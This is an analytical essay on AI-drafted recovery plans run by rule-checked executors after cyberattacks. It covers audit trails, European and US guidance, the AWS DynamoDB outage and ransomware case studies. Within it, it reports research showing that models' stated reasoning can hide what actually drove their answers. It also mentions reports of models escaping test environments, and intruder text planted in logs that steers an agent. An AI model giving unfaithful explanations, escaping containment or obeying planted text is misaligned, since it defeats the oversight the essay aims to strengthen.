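In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026) observes that security teams can usually tell what an agent is allowed to do, and asks whether they can prove what it did. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a small security blog, lists what ordinary logging tends to leave out: what the model saw, why it picked a tool and whose authority it acted under. Darinor recommends recording these details in the software around the model, which handles every prompt before the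 model receives it.

For the database restore, a fuller record might contain:

```
step:              restore-database, from plan version 4
evidence seen:     logins from Thursday 08:00 to Friday 08:00, all alerts,
                   dependency table (exact prompt saved)
evidence missing:  logins before Thursday 08:00
model and prompt:  planner model, dated version; prompt template 12
rejected plans:    version 1: no destination for the database
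                   version 2: used Tuesday 01:00, but omitted inspections
                   version 3: website before application
checks passed:     format, permissions, order, live state, policy (rules v31)
checks not run:    search for new administrator accounts
approver:          incident lead, Friday 09:50
approver's answer: "Thursday 09:00, from the first alert"
state before:      no database in the clean room
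state after:       database running, restored from Thursday 01:00
```

In the second rejected plan, the planner chose Tuesday's backup, and the validator rejected the plan for an unrelated reason. An auditor who saw only the approved plan would not know that the planner had changed its choice of backup, the most important setting in the recovery.

The company should save the exact prompt, because a list of sources doesn't show which parts of a long log the software cut to make it fit. In some products, saving it takes little space. Rubrik states that its models receive only metadata, such as job numbers, error codes and timestamps, and never the contents of backups. A customer could therefore keep everything the model received, and an auditor could conclude from Rubrik's statement that the model couldn't have found a new administrator account by reading the backup.

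Relying on the model's provider to keep a copy is risky. Darinor gives OpenAI's default retention period as 30 days, or zero for customers whose terms rule out retention, and an investigation can easily take longer. The company's own copy also has to survive the attack, so it belongs where neither the intruder nor the planner can rewrite it.

A hash chain can reveal tampering because every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If somebody later changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" in the database entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source tool that uses such a chain for AI agents, so that customers can verify that nobody has edited an audit trail run by the vendor. Someone who controls the whole chain could still change an entry and recalculate the fingerprints without being detected, unless the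 customer keeps a recent fingerprint elsewhere. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was accurate when it was written.

### Why the model's own explanation isn't enough

The record above leaves out the planner's stated reason for its choice. Suppose the planner wrote that Thursday 01:00 was the newest backup from before the first sign of an intruder. That reason is sensible, but it may not be what determined the choice. If the prompt included a sample plan that restored the previous day's backup, the model might have copied the sample and then written a justification.

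Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In the usual test, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reviews work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that hints could change a model's answer without any corresponding change in its reasoning.

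Newer models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which such models often acknowledged a hint less than 20% of the time. Young (2026), cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), tested 12 publicly downloadable models and found them faithful 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

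A second kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler, to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work in which the reasoning stopped affecting the answer 70% to 85% of the way through. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study that calls some reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

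The same paper cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. That is mildly encouraging for recovery, since working out an order for five systems probably takes some reasoning. Picking the break-in time may not take any, because the first alert is the obvious candidate and a model could choose it immediately and fill in the reasons afterwards.

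*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that leaves out one influence is incomplete, but the steps it does give may still have contributed to the answer. The experiments used three small models on multiple-choice questions, so they are weak evidence about recovery planners. The omission matters to an auditor whether or not the reasoning is faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research that separates faithfulness from "monitorability" because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

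The company should save both the reasoning a model writes before answering and the one-line reason attached to its plan, if the provider releases both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning can diverge from the answer it then gives, so the one-line reason may leave out something the longer reasoning contained.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity of a model's successive layers into words at each reasoning step. They then train a classifier to detect where the stated reasoning becomes unfaithful, and report that the method carries over to other datasets and types of model. It requires access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet doesn't have.

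The company can run a simpler test with the saved prompt. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factors listed as decisive in a model's explanation and checking whether its answer changes as that explanation implies. The planner's stated reason for choosing Thursday was that the first sign of the intruder came later that morning. The investigators could add a suspicious Tuesday login to a copy of the evidence and run the planner 20 times. If it still chose Thursday in most runs, the choice didn't depend on the stated reason. If it switched to Tuesday, the explanation would gain support, although the sample plan might still have had some influence, which the investigators could test by removing the sample. The company can run these tests only if the provider still offers the same version of the model.

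### Judging the plan instead of the planner

A defender of the design could reply that the planner's real reasons hardly matter if the plan has the right order, a clean backup and proper tests. Experienced engineers also act on hunches they never write down, and people don't reject a good plan because the engineer can't explain where it came from.

The reply is right about anything that a person or a validator can check against independent facts. For example, the model's reasons don't affect whether the order of the five systems fits the dependency table. The reply is also a good argument for paying for checks before explanations.

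It works less well for the break-in time, because the plan contains only the value. The approver has to go back to the evidence, and if some of it is missing, how the planner filled the gap matters. The content of a plan also doesn't show why a step was left out. A plan without a search for new administrator accounts looks the same whether the planner had a reason to omit the search or never considered it.

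The company also can't learn much about the next plan by judging this one. If the planner chose Thursday because the logs covered only one day, the company should keep its logs for longer. But if the planner was copying the sample in its prompt, longer logs won't help, and the planner may make the same mistake in the next attack.

### What European law requires

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers, investment firms and similar businesses to record all IT incidents and to identify, document and address the root causes. If the invented company were a bank, the execution log alone probably wouldn't be enough to meet this requirement, because every step in it is marked as successful.

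Firms must also report major incidents to their supervisor in stages. They send an initial notification, then an intermediate report when the situation changes significantly, and a final report once they have finished the root cause analysis and can replace estimates with actual figures. Downtime and lost data help determine how serious an incident is. The executor's timestamps would help firms calculate the downtime, and the recovery point would help them work out how much data they lost.

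DORA's rules on recovery are fairly concrete. Article 11 requires documented plans and procedures for keeping critical functions going (Naskar, *Article 11, Response And Recovery, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*). More detailed rules require each plan to specify the conditions that activate it and the actions to take (Springlex, *Article 26 ICT response and recovery plans*, 2024). Under Article 12, firms must document and periodically test their restoration procedures (Springlex, *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods*, 2022). A firm that restores with its own systems must use ones that are physically and logically separate from the source, which is close to requiring a clean room. Integrity checks must follow, according to the summary in The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.12*. Elastio, which sells recovery software, adds that all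 but the smallest firms must include cyberattacks in the scenarios they test.

These rules fit a prepared runbook better than a plan that a model drafts during an attack, because nobody can test the model's plan in advance. A bank could instead document and rehearse the process around the model, including the action catalogue, the validator, the approval step and a few standing fallback plans. DORA doesn't settle whether a supervisor should accept that. It also doesn't require deterministic execution, so a bank whose staff restored everything by hand could comply if it had documented and tested the procedure.

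The EU's AI Act has stricter rules on logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them can interpret their output, override it and stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Approving a plan in advance would cover part of the oversight requirement, provided somebody could also halt the executor.

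A recovery planner for an ordinary company probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The closest high-risk category covers safety components used to run critical infrastructure, including critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A planner that restored a water company's control systems would be harder to classify, especially if the company also used it after ordinary breakdowns.

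Companies in that position have some time to comply, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the new deadline is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act doesn't require deterministic execution. The closest requirement is in Article 15, under which high-risk systems must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but a system can do that without producing identical output each time.

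### What American and other agencies advise

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 recommends that organisations record what they do during an investigation and preserve the integrity and provenance of those records. It also recommends verifying backups before using them and verifying the restored systems afterwards. The company's execution log would help with the record-keeping, but the database's consistency test wouldn't be enough to verify the restored systems.

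In October 2026 NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, their advice on AI agents that exceed their instructions. Johnson (2026) writes in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the advice followed a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

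A planner that can only write a plan for a person to approve is mostly outside that description, but many of the practices would suit it anyway. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building a way to stop it quickly. They also recommend drills, and one of the ten practices is to collect and keep evidence. Johnson reports that they warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor an agent and want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

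The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's rules or safeguards. If a recovery agent deleted old backups on its own initiative, against company policy, that could count. If it deleted them because of text an intruder had planted in a log, the agencies would treat the action as instructed and the planted text as the main cause. The restore of Thursday's backup wouldn't count, because the executor followed an approved plan and broke no rule. A company that used this definition to decide which recoveries to investigate would therefore miss that restore, its most expensive mistake.

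Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves the victims of such incidents exposed. More advice is on the way. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's incident response guidelines and do further work on monitoring and evidence collection. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for advanced AI.)

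Japan's AI Safety Institute considers existing incident frameworks inadequate for AI, partly because they don't deal with "unobservable decision rationales". It warns that a company that can't work out how far an AI incident has spread may shut down far more than it needs to. For the invented company, a record of which plans used the same prompt would limit that problem. If the sample plan turned out to be at fault, the team could recheck the recoveries that relied on it and leave the others running.

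The US agencies' October guidance treats the nondeterminism of AI agents as a reason for extra preparation, but because it is voluntary, it can't require deterministic execution. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, came closer to recommending it. With CISA, the NSA and other agencies, it advised organisations to consider the full range of solutions for repetitive tasks, since some may be less risky than agentic AI. A monthly test restore of the same five systems is one such task, and a script written and tested once could run it without a model.

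## What is and is not guaranteed when conditions are new

A company can script its monthly test restore because it knows in advance what every step will do. In a real attack, something is likely to differ from the rehearsal. An executor with fixed rules can still offer a guarantee then, but only a conditional one:

```
if:
  1. the rules name the forbidden state
  2. the catalogue correctly describes every effect of each action
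  3. the state that the executor reads is the real one when it acts
  4. nothing changes the systems without going through the executor
then:
  no run enters the forbidden state
```

Suppose the invented company forbids any network path between the clean room and production until the restored systems pass inspection. The recovery starts with no such path. Before each step, the executor reads the current state, works out what the step would change, and refuses the step if the result is forbidden. If the reading and the description of the step are both correct, the step can't open a forbidden path. Nothing else changes the systems between steps, so the same is true of every later step.

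The guarantee is the same whether a skilled engineer, a language model or a random number generator wrote the plan, and this is the design's main strength. But the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a safe state. For example, if the company also forbids unknown administrator accounts in production, the intruder may have broken that rule before the recovery began.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the company will recover. An executor that refused every step would never open a forbidden path, but the website would stay down permanently. Computer scientists call a guarantee that something bad won't happen a safety property, and a guarantee that something good will eventually happen a liveness property. Recovery needs both, and liveness depends on things that rules can't provide, such as a surviving clean backup.

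### Breaking the premises one at a time

On Wednesday, the day after the break-in, the company dismissed a warehouse manager and closed his account. The account is still open in Tuesday's backup, so restoring the identity service from that backup lets him log in again. The company's rules cover unknown administrator accounts, but not a known, ordinary account like his. A rule to close again every account closed since the recovery point would be easy to write, but someone would first have to think of it.

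Two other people joined the company that Wednesday. Its cloud email service copies the staff list from the identity service and deletes the mailbox of anyone who isn't on it. When the executor reconnects the restored identity service, whose list lacks the two new employees, the email service deletes their mailboxes. Even a rule against deleting mailboxes wouldn't help, because the catalogue describes the step only as opening a network path. Such effects can also trigger others. In the test system that Gupta and colleagues built, the hidden workflow that lowers an employee's clearance can trigger another that takes equipment away. Logs of every database change would reveal these chains, but the researchers note that such logs are slow and expensive and often require special access.

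The third premise fails if the system map is outdated or the break-in time is wrong. Suppose an engineer connected the clean room to production by a second cable last month and forgot to record it. The executor tests the link on its map, finds it closed and continues, but anything harmful in the restored file server can reach production through the second cable. Commvault's *Frontier AI Resilience Checklist* (2026) warns that companies test most recovery plans once, on systems that have since changed. Commvault gives no figures and sells products to address the problem, but the warning is plausible, since systems change every week and updating diagrams is tedious.

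The last premise fails if an administrator manually opens the restored file server to production for a few minutes to fetch a payroll spreadsheet. The executor can't block or log a command it never receives. The company could withdraw administrators' rights during the recovery, but they will need those rights if the executor stops and someone has to intervene. A sensible compromise is an emergency account that raises an alarm whenever somebody uses it. Automatic jobs can also bypass the executor, including the nightly job that deletes old backups.

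### Oars, rowlocks and sea monsters

Adding another rule or precondition after each of these failures would never make the list complete. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, explained why in *Circumscription* (1980). In 1960 he had proposed a program that would decide what to do by logical deduction from what it knew. To deduce that an action would succeed, the program needed a list of the conditions for success, which turned out to need "an impractical and implausible number of qualifications". McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

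McCarthy's example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right size for each other. Anyone can add further conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of one more. McCarthy also imagines giving a river-crossing puzzle to an inventive dunce, who proposes a bridge, then a helicopter. When told the solution, the dunce objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

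The database step described earlier has three preconditions, but others could easily be added, such as enough disk space, a valid software licence, a working clock and access to the server room. Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, describes the same problem in today's runbooks, which can't list every variable in an incident together with every way to resolve it. Teams update the runbook after an incident, and then a similar problem arises that the update doesn't cover.

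McCarthy's answer was to assume that nothing prevents an action except what the known facts imply. In simplified form, the reasoning for the database would be:

```
rule:        the restore works unless something prevents it
facts:       nothing known prevents it
conjecture:  nothing prevents it
new fact:    the clean room's disks are full
result:      withdraw the conjecture
```

McCarthy called this reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel a conclusion, which never happens to a valid conclusion in ordinary logic. He cautioned that someone solving a puzzle can assume there is no bridge and no leak, but on a real river bank that is a guess, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on its plan.

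Every executor relies on this guess when it starts a step, whether or not its builders noticed. A confidence score wouldn't remove the problem. McCarthy argued that people don't normally give the sea monster a low probability, because they never consider it. Likewise, a planner's 95% confidence score doesn't cover possibilities missing from its analysis.

In recovery, the qualification problem is more serious for rules about harm than for preconditions. If the plan omits a precondition, the restore will probably fail its success test and the company will lose some hours, but a restore can pass every test and still cause a harm that the rules omit.

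### The night Amazon's planner and executor collided

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a severe outage in October 2025 in a system that separated planning from execution and contained no language model. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Software finds its network address by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS constantly changes DynamoDB's DNS records as it adds machines and removes broken ones.

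A component called the DNS Planner monitors the machines that receive DynamoDB's traffic and regularly writes a plan for which ones to use and how much traffic each should get. Three independent copies of another component, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. AWS runs them in separate locations so that one failure can't stop the updates. Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

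The failure needed an unlucky sequence of events. The plan numbers here are invented:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, and starts to apply it to a long list of addresses. Unusual delays force it to keep retrying.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many more plans, up to plan 150.
3. Enactor B applies plan 150 to the whole list quickly. It then starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150.
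4. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check was correct when it ran, but is now out of date.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. This removes every network address behind DynamoDB's name.
6. The plan in force no longer exists, which leaves the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor can apply another plan, so people have to repair it by hand.

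The name stopped working at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October.

| Time | Event | Time since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 00:38 | Engineers trace the outage to DNS | 50 minutes |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools that the engineers need | 1 hour 27 minutes |
| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit new work and start restarting parts of EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers | 4 hours 26 minutes |
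| 05:28 | EC2 can start new servers again, but many have no working network connection | 5 hours 40 minutes |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of machines that fail health checks | 9 hours 48 minutes |
| 13:50 | EC2 works normally | 14 hours 2 minutes |
| 14:20 | The last of the main disruptions ends | 14 hours 32 minutes |

Repairing the original fault took less than a fifth of that time. Most of the rest was spent on problems the fault had caused. EC2's management software must hold a current lease on each physical server before it can start anything new there, and renewing the leases depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew the leases that had expired across the region during the outage, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. These retries kept the software from making any progress,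 although retrying is a reasonable response to a single failed renewal.

AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Its engineers cautiously tried several remedies, and after nearly two hours found that limiting new work and restarting selected machines cleared the queue. Later, new servers were joining before their network settings had arrived, so automatic health checks removed healthy machines from service, which made matters worse. Engineers stopped that by turning off the automatic removal.

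The case shows that separating the planner from the executor doesn't protect a company from applying a good plan too late. As far as AWS reports, nothing was wrong with the old plan when the Planner wrote it. The third premise failed because the Enactor relied on an outdated observation. If it had compared plan numbers in the same indivisible operation that changed the address, it would have rejected the old plan. Blocking any deletion that would leave an address empty would also have prevented the outage. AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

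The AWS case is weak evidence about plans that a language model drafts, because replacing the Planner with a language model would have left the same flaw in the Enactors. AWS also doesn't report how many plans the system had applied without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from this one night. This particular race is less likely in a recovery, which runs one approved plan, than in AWS's system, which continually replaces its plans. But a recovery plan can easily wait longer than a DNS plan. If the invented company's recovery stalls for several days, the backup that the validator checked on Friday may have expired. The executor should check the backup again immediately before the restore, and lock it so that nothing can remove it between the check and the restore.

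### Three recoveries that outgrew their plans

Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Outer Hebrides, suffered a ransomware attack on 7 November 2023. Audit Scotland's *The 2023/24 audit of Comhairle nan Eilean Siar* (2025) reports that the attackers encrypted all its servers and that staff couldn't use the backups at the disaster recovery site. Many departments had plans for continuing to work during a disruption but didn't use them, because the attack was bigger than anything the plans were designed for. Departments that used their plans found them a helpful framework but often had to improvise.

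Some of the improvisation was very good. The council paid its staff on time in November by repeating the previous month's salaries, and corrected overtime and expenses later. It paid welfare benefits from old records and accepted that it might overpay some people. No catalogue of restore operations would include repeating last month's payroll, but doing so solved the most urgent problem, and the council could correct most of the errors afterwards. The technical recovery was much slower. Staff had to work out how systems depended on one another, and the main accounting system did not come back until October 2024.

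The council's recovery is an imperfect test of good plans under new conditions, because the council had never finalised its plans for cyber incidents and disaster recovery, and five of its 17 IT posts were vacant. Better preparation would probably have shortened the recovery. But investigators never established how the attackers got in, so a plan that required a confirmed break-in time could not have got past its first decision.

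The British Library's recovery from an attack in October 2023 failed at a different point. *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024), the library's report, explains that it still had secure copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed servers and left it without usable infrastructure on which to restore them. Several of its most important programs couldn't return in their old form because they no longer had a supplier or wouldn't run on the new, more secure systems. A planner could have chosen a clean backup and the right order and still had nowhere to restore the data. The library now recommends regular practice for losing all systems at once, as well as for losing each one.

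The Scottish Environment Protection Agency's *Cyber Attack* (2021) reports that after the attack of December 2020, staff couldn't share the plans for business continuity, disaster recovery or cyber incidents because the files were on storage that the attack had made unavailable. The agency had no printed or offline copies. Its managers still identified the most critical work quickly, and it was issuing flood warnings on 24 December.

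None of these organisations used a language model to draft its plans, so we can't tell from their experience whether one would have helped. A model might have helped trace the council's undocumented dependencies, but it couldn't have supplied the new servers that the British Library needed.

### Five ways to respond

Suppose the invented company's application fails to start at 18:00 on Friday, eight hours into the recovery. It needs a licence server that was installed last month and is missing from the dependency table.

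| Response | What it means here | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Keep the restored systems as they are and start nothing new | Nobody responds, and a clean backup expires |
| Hand over to a person | Call the engineer who looks after the application | The engineer fixes it by hand and skips the safety rules |
| Fall back to a simpler runbook | Put up a basic web page and take orders by phone | The runbook is on the encrypted file server |
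| Replan within the catalogue | The model adds a step to restore the licence server | The model chooses an infected backup |
| Let the model improvise | The model writes a command to get round the licence check | Nobody knows what else the command changes |

The company can combine these within a few minutes by stopping the application, letting any unrelated restore continue, calling the engineer and taking orders by phone. Falling back deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it reduces the pressure to take risks with the main recovery. The Hebridean council's salary payments were a fallback of this kind, although the council had to improvise them.

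Whether to wait for a person depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the software's immediate response is wrong, and q the chance that it is still wrong after a person has decided. W is the number of hours that a wrong response would add to the outage, and t is the number of hours the company would wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

(p − q) × W > t

In the clean room, a wrong response might mean repeating the database restore, so W is 5 hours. Waiting one hour for a person is worthwhile only if the person lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 20 percentage points. The software might as well try its own fix while it waits for the person to answer. In production, a wrong response could reinfect everything. If that would add 50 hours, waiting is worthwhile if the person lowers the chance of a mistake by more than 2 points. Nobody knows p in an unfamiliar incident, but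 the company hardly needs to know it in production because the threshold is so low.

The formula fails in extreme cases. If the engineer can't be reached until 09:00 on Monday, t is 63 hours, which is longer than the delay from a mistake even if the mistake were certain to happen. Under the formula, the software would then go ahead, but it should still wait if a mistake could destroy something that no amount of extra time can recover. The harm from waiting can also increase suddenly, for example when the last clean backup expires.

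Researchers at KTH, a Swedish university, have trained software to make a similar trade-off in a simulated industrial plant. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the agent, which reads six counts of network traffic and chooses from a fixed set of actions: do nothing, reset one of five components, or reset all the machines in two parts of the network at once. A reset shuts the intruder out but may interrupt the plant. The agent did almost as well as one that could see the full state of the system. But it estimated how far the intruder had got by using a model of how that attacker behaves, which may be wrong if the attack is new. The researchers didn't study other types of attack.

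### How replanning hands control back

Replanning within the catalogue looks like a comfortable middle course, and for one or two revisions it probably is. With enough revisions, the separation disappears. An executor running a single approved plan picks each step from the plan and the responses it has recorded. If the model writes a new plan after every response, the rule becomes

next step = first step of the plan the model has just written

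This is an ordinary AI agent that chooses each action as it goes, with some extra documentation. The planner that Gao and colleagues built is partly like this, because it replans when the alerts don't match its predictions.

The conditional guarantee still holds, because it does not depend on who wrote the plan. As long as every new version uses only catalogue actions and the executor applies the same rules before every step, no run enters a state that the rules forbid. The guarantee's second premise fails if the model improvises a command, because nobody has described that command's effects in advance.

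When the company replans, it loses all the other benefits of separating planning from execution. Nobody has rehearsed the new plan. The approver, who studied one plan on Friday morning, now has to approve a series of small changes, which people are bad at checking. The model also has to read error messages from the restored systems, and the intruder may have written some of those messages. An intruder who can make a step fail can also choose when the model reads them.

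A company can keep most of the benefit by limiting what a revision may change. It could allow the model two revisions, restrict them to steps that haven't started, and hand the recovery to a person after that. A person should approve any change to the recovery point or to the conditions for reconnecting to production. The approval screen should show the differences between the old plan and the new one, because an approver who has to reread 30 steps to find the one that changed may well miss it.

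### What the experiments compare

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare fixed and adaptive execution in a cyber-recovery under conditions that the plan's authors hadn't foreseen. The nearest evidence comes from the everyday work of keeping online services running.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026) tested AI agents and a fixed runbook on a service whose faults accumulate over time. Four of the runbook's 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired. Keep-agent, the most active of the language-model agents, took 69 actions with the model Kimi K2.5, and two of them reached such a fault. With GPT-5.6 Luna, three of its actions did. The rates per action were about equally poor, at roughly 2% for the runbook and 3% for Keep-agent with Kimi K2.5, and the counts are too small to tell which was better.

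The agents failed in a different way from the runbook. Keep-agent correctly located 34% of the faults but then did nothing about them, and nearly half of its actions hit no live fault. Another agent handled 17% of the faults in a short run with five faults, but only 7% with ten. That drop matters for recovery because an attack usually breaks many things at once. The agents were also much better at finding faults than at fixing them, which suggests using a model for diagnosis and leaving the repair to somebody else.

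*StepFly* (2025) supports using a fixed structure for familiar problems. It uses a language model to turn a written troubleshooting guide into a graph of steps, then requires an agent to follow that graph as it investigates. This made the agents more accurate and efficient, and running independent steps in parallel cut the time by a further 33% to 70% on guides that allowed it. But the method needs an existing guide, which the team lacks when conditions are new.

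A company could run the missing comparison on a small scale during its regular recovery rehearsals. A colleague would secretly change one thing, such as removing the licence server from the dependency table or filling the clean room's disks. The team would then recover from the same backups twice, once with an executor that stops and calls a person and once with a model that may replan. The team should also plant a harmless fake intruder account in the later backups and count a run as successful only if that account doesn't come back, because measuring speed alone would favour quickly restoring a backup that contains the account.
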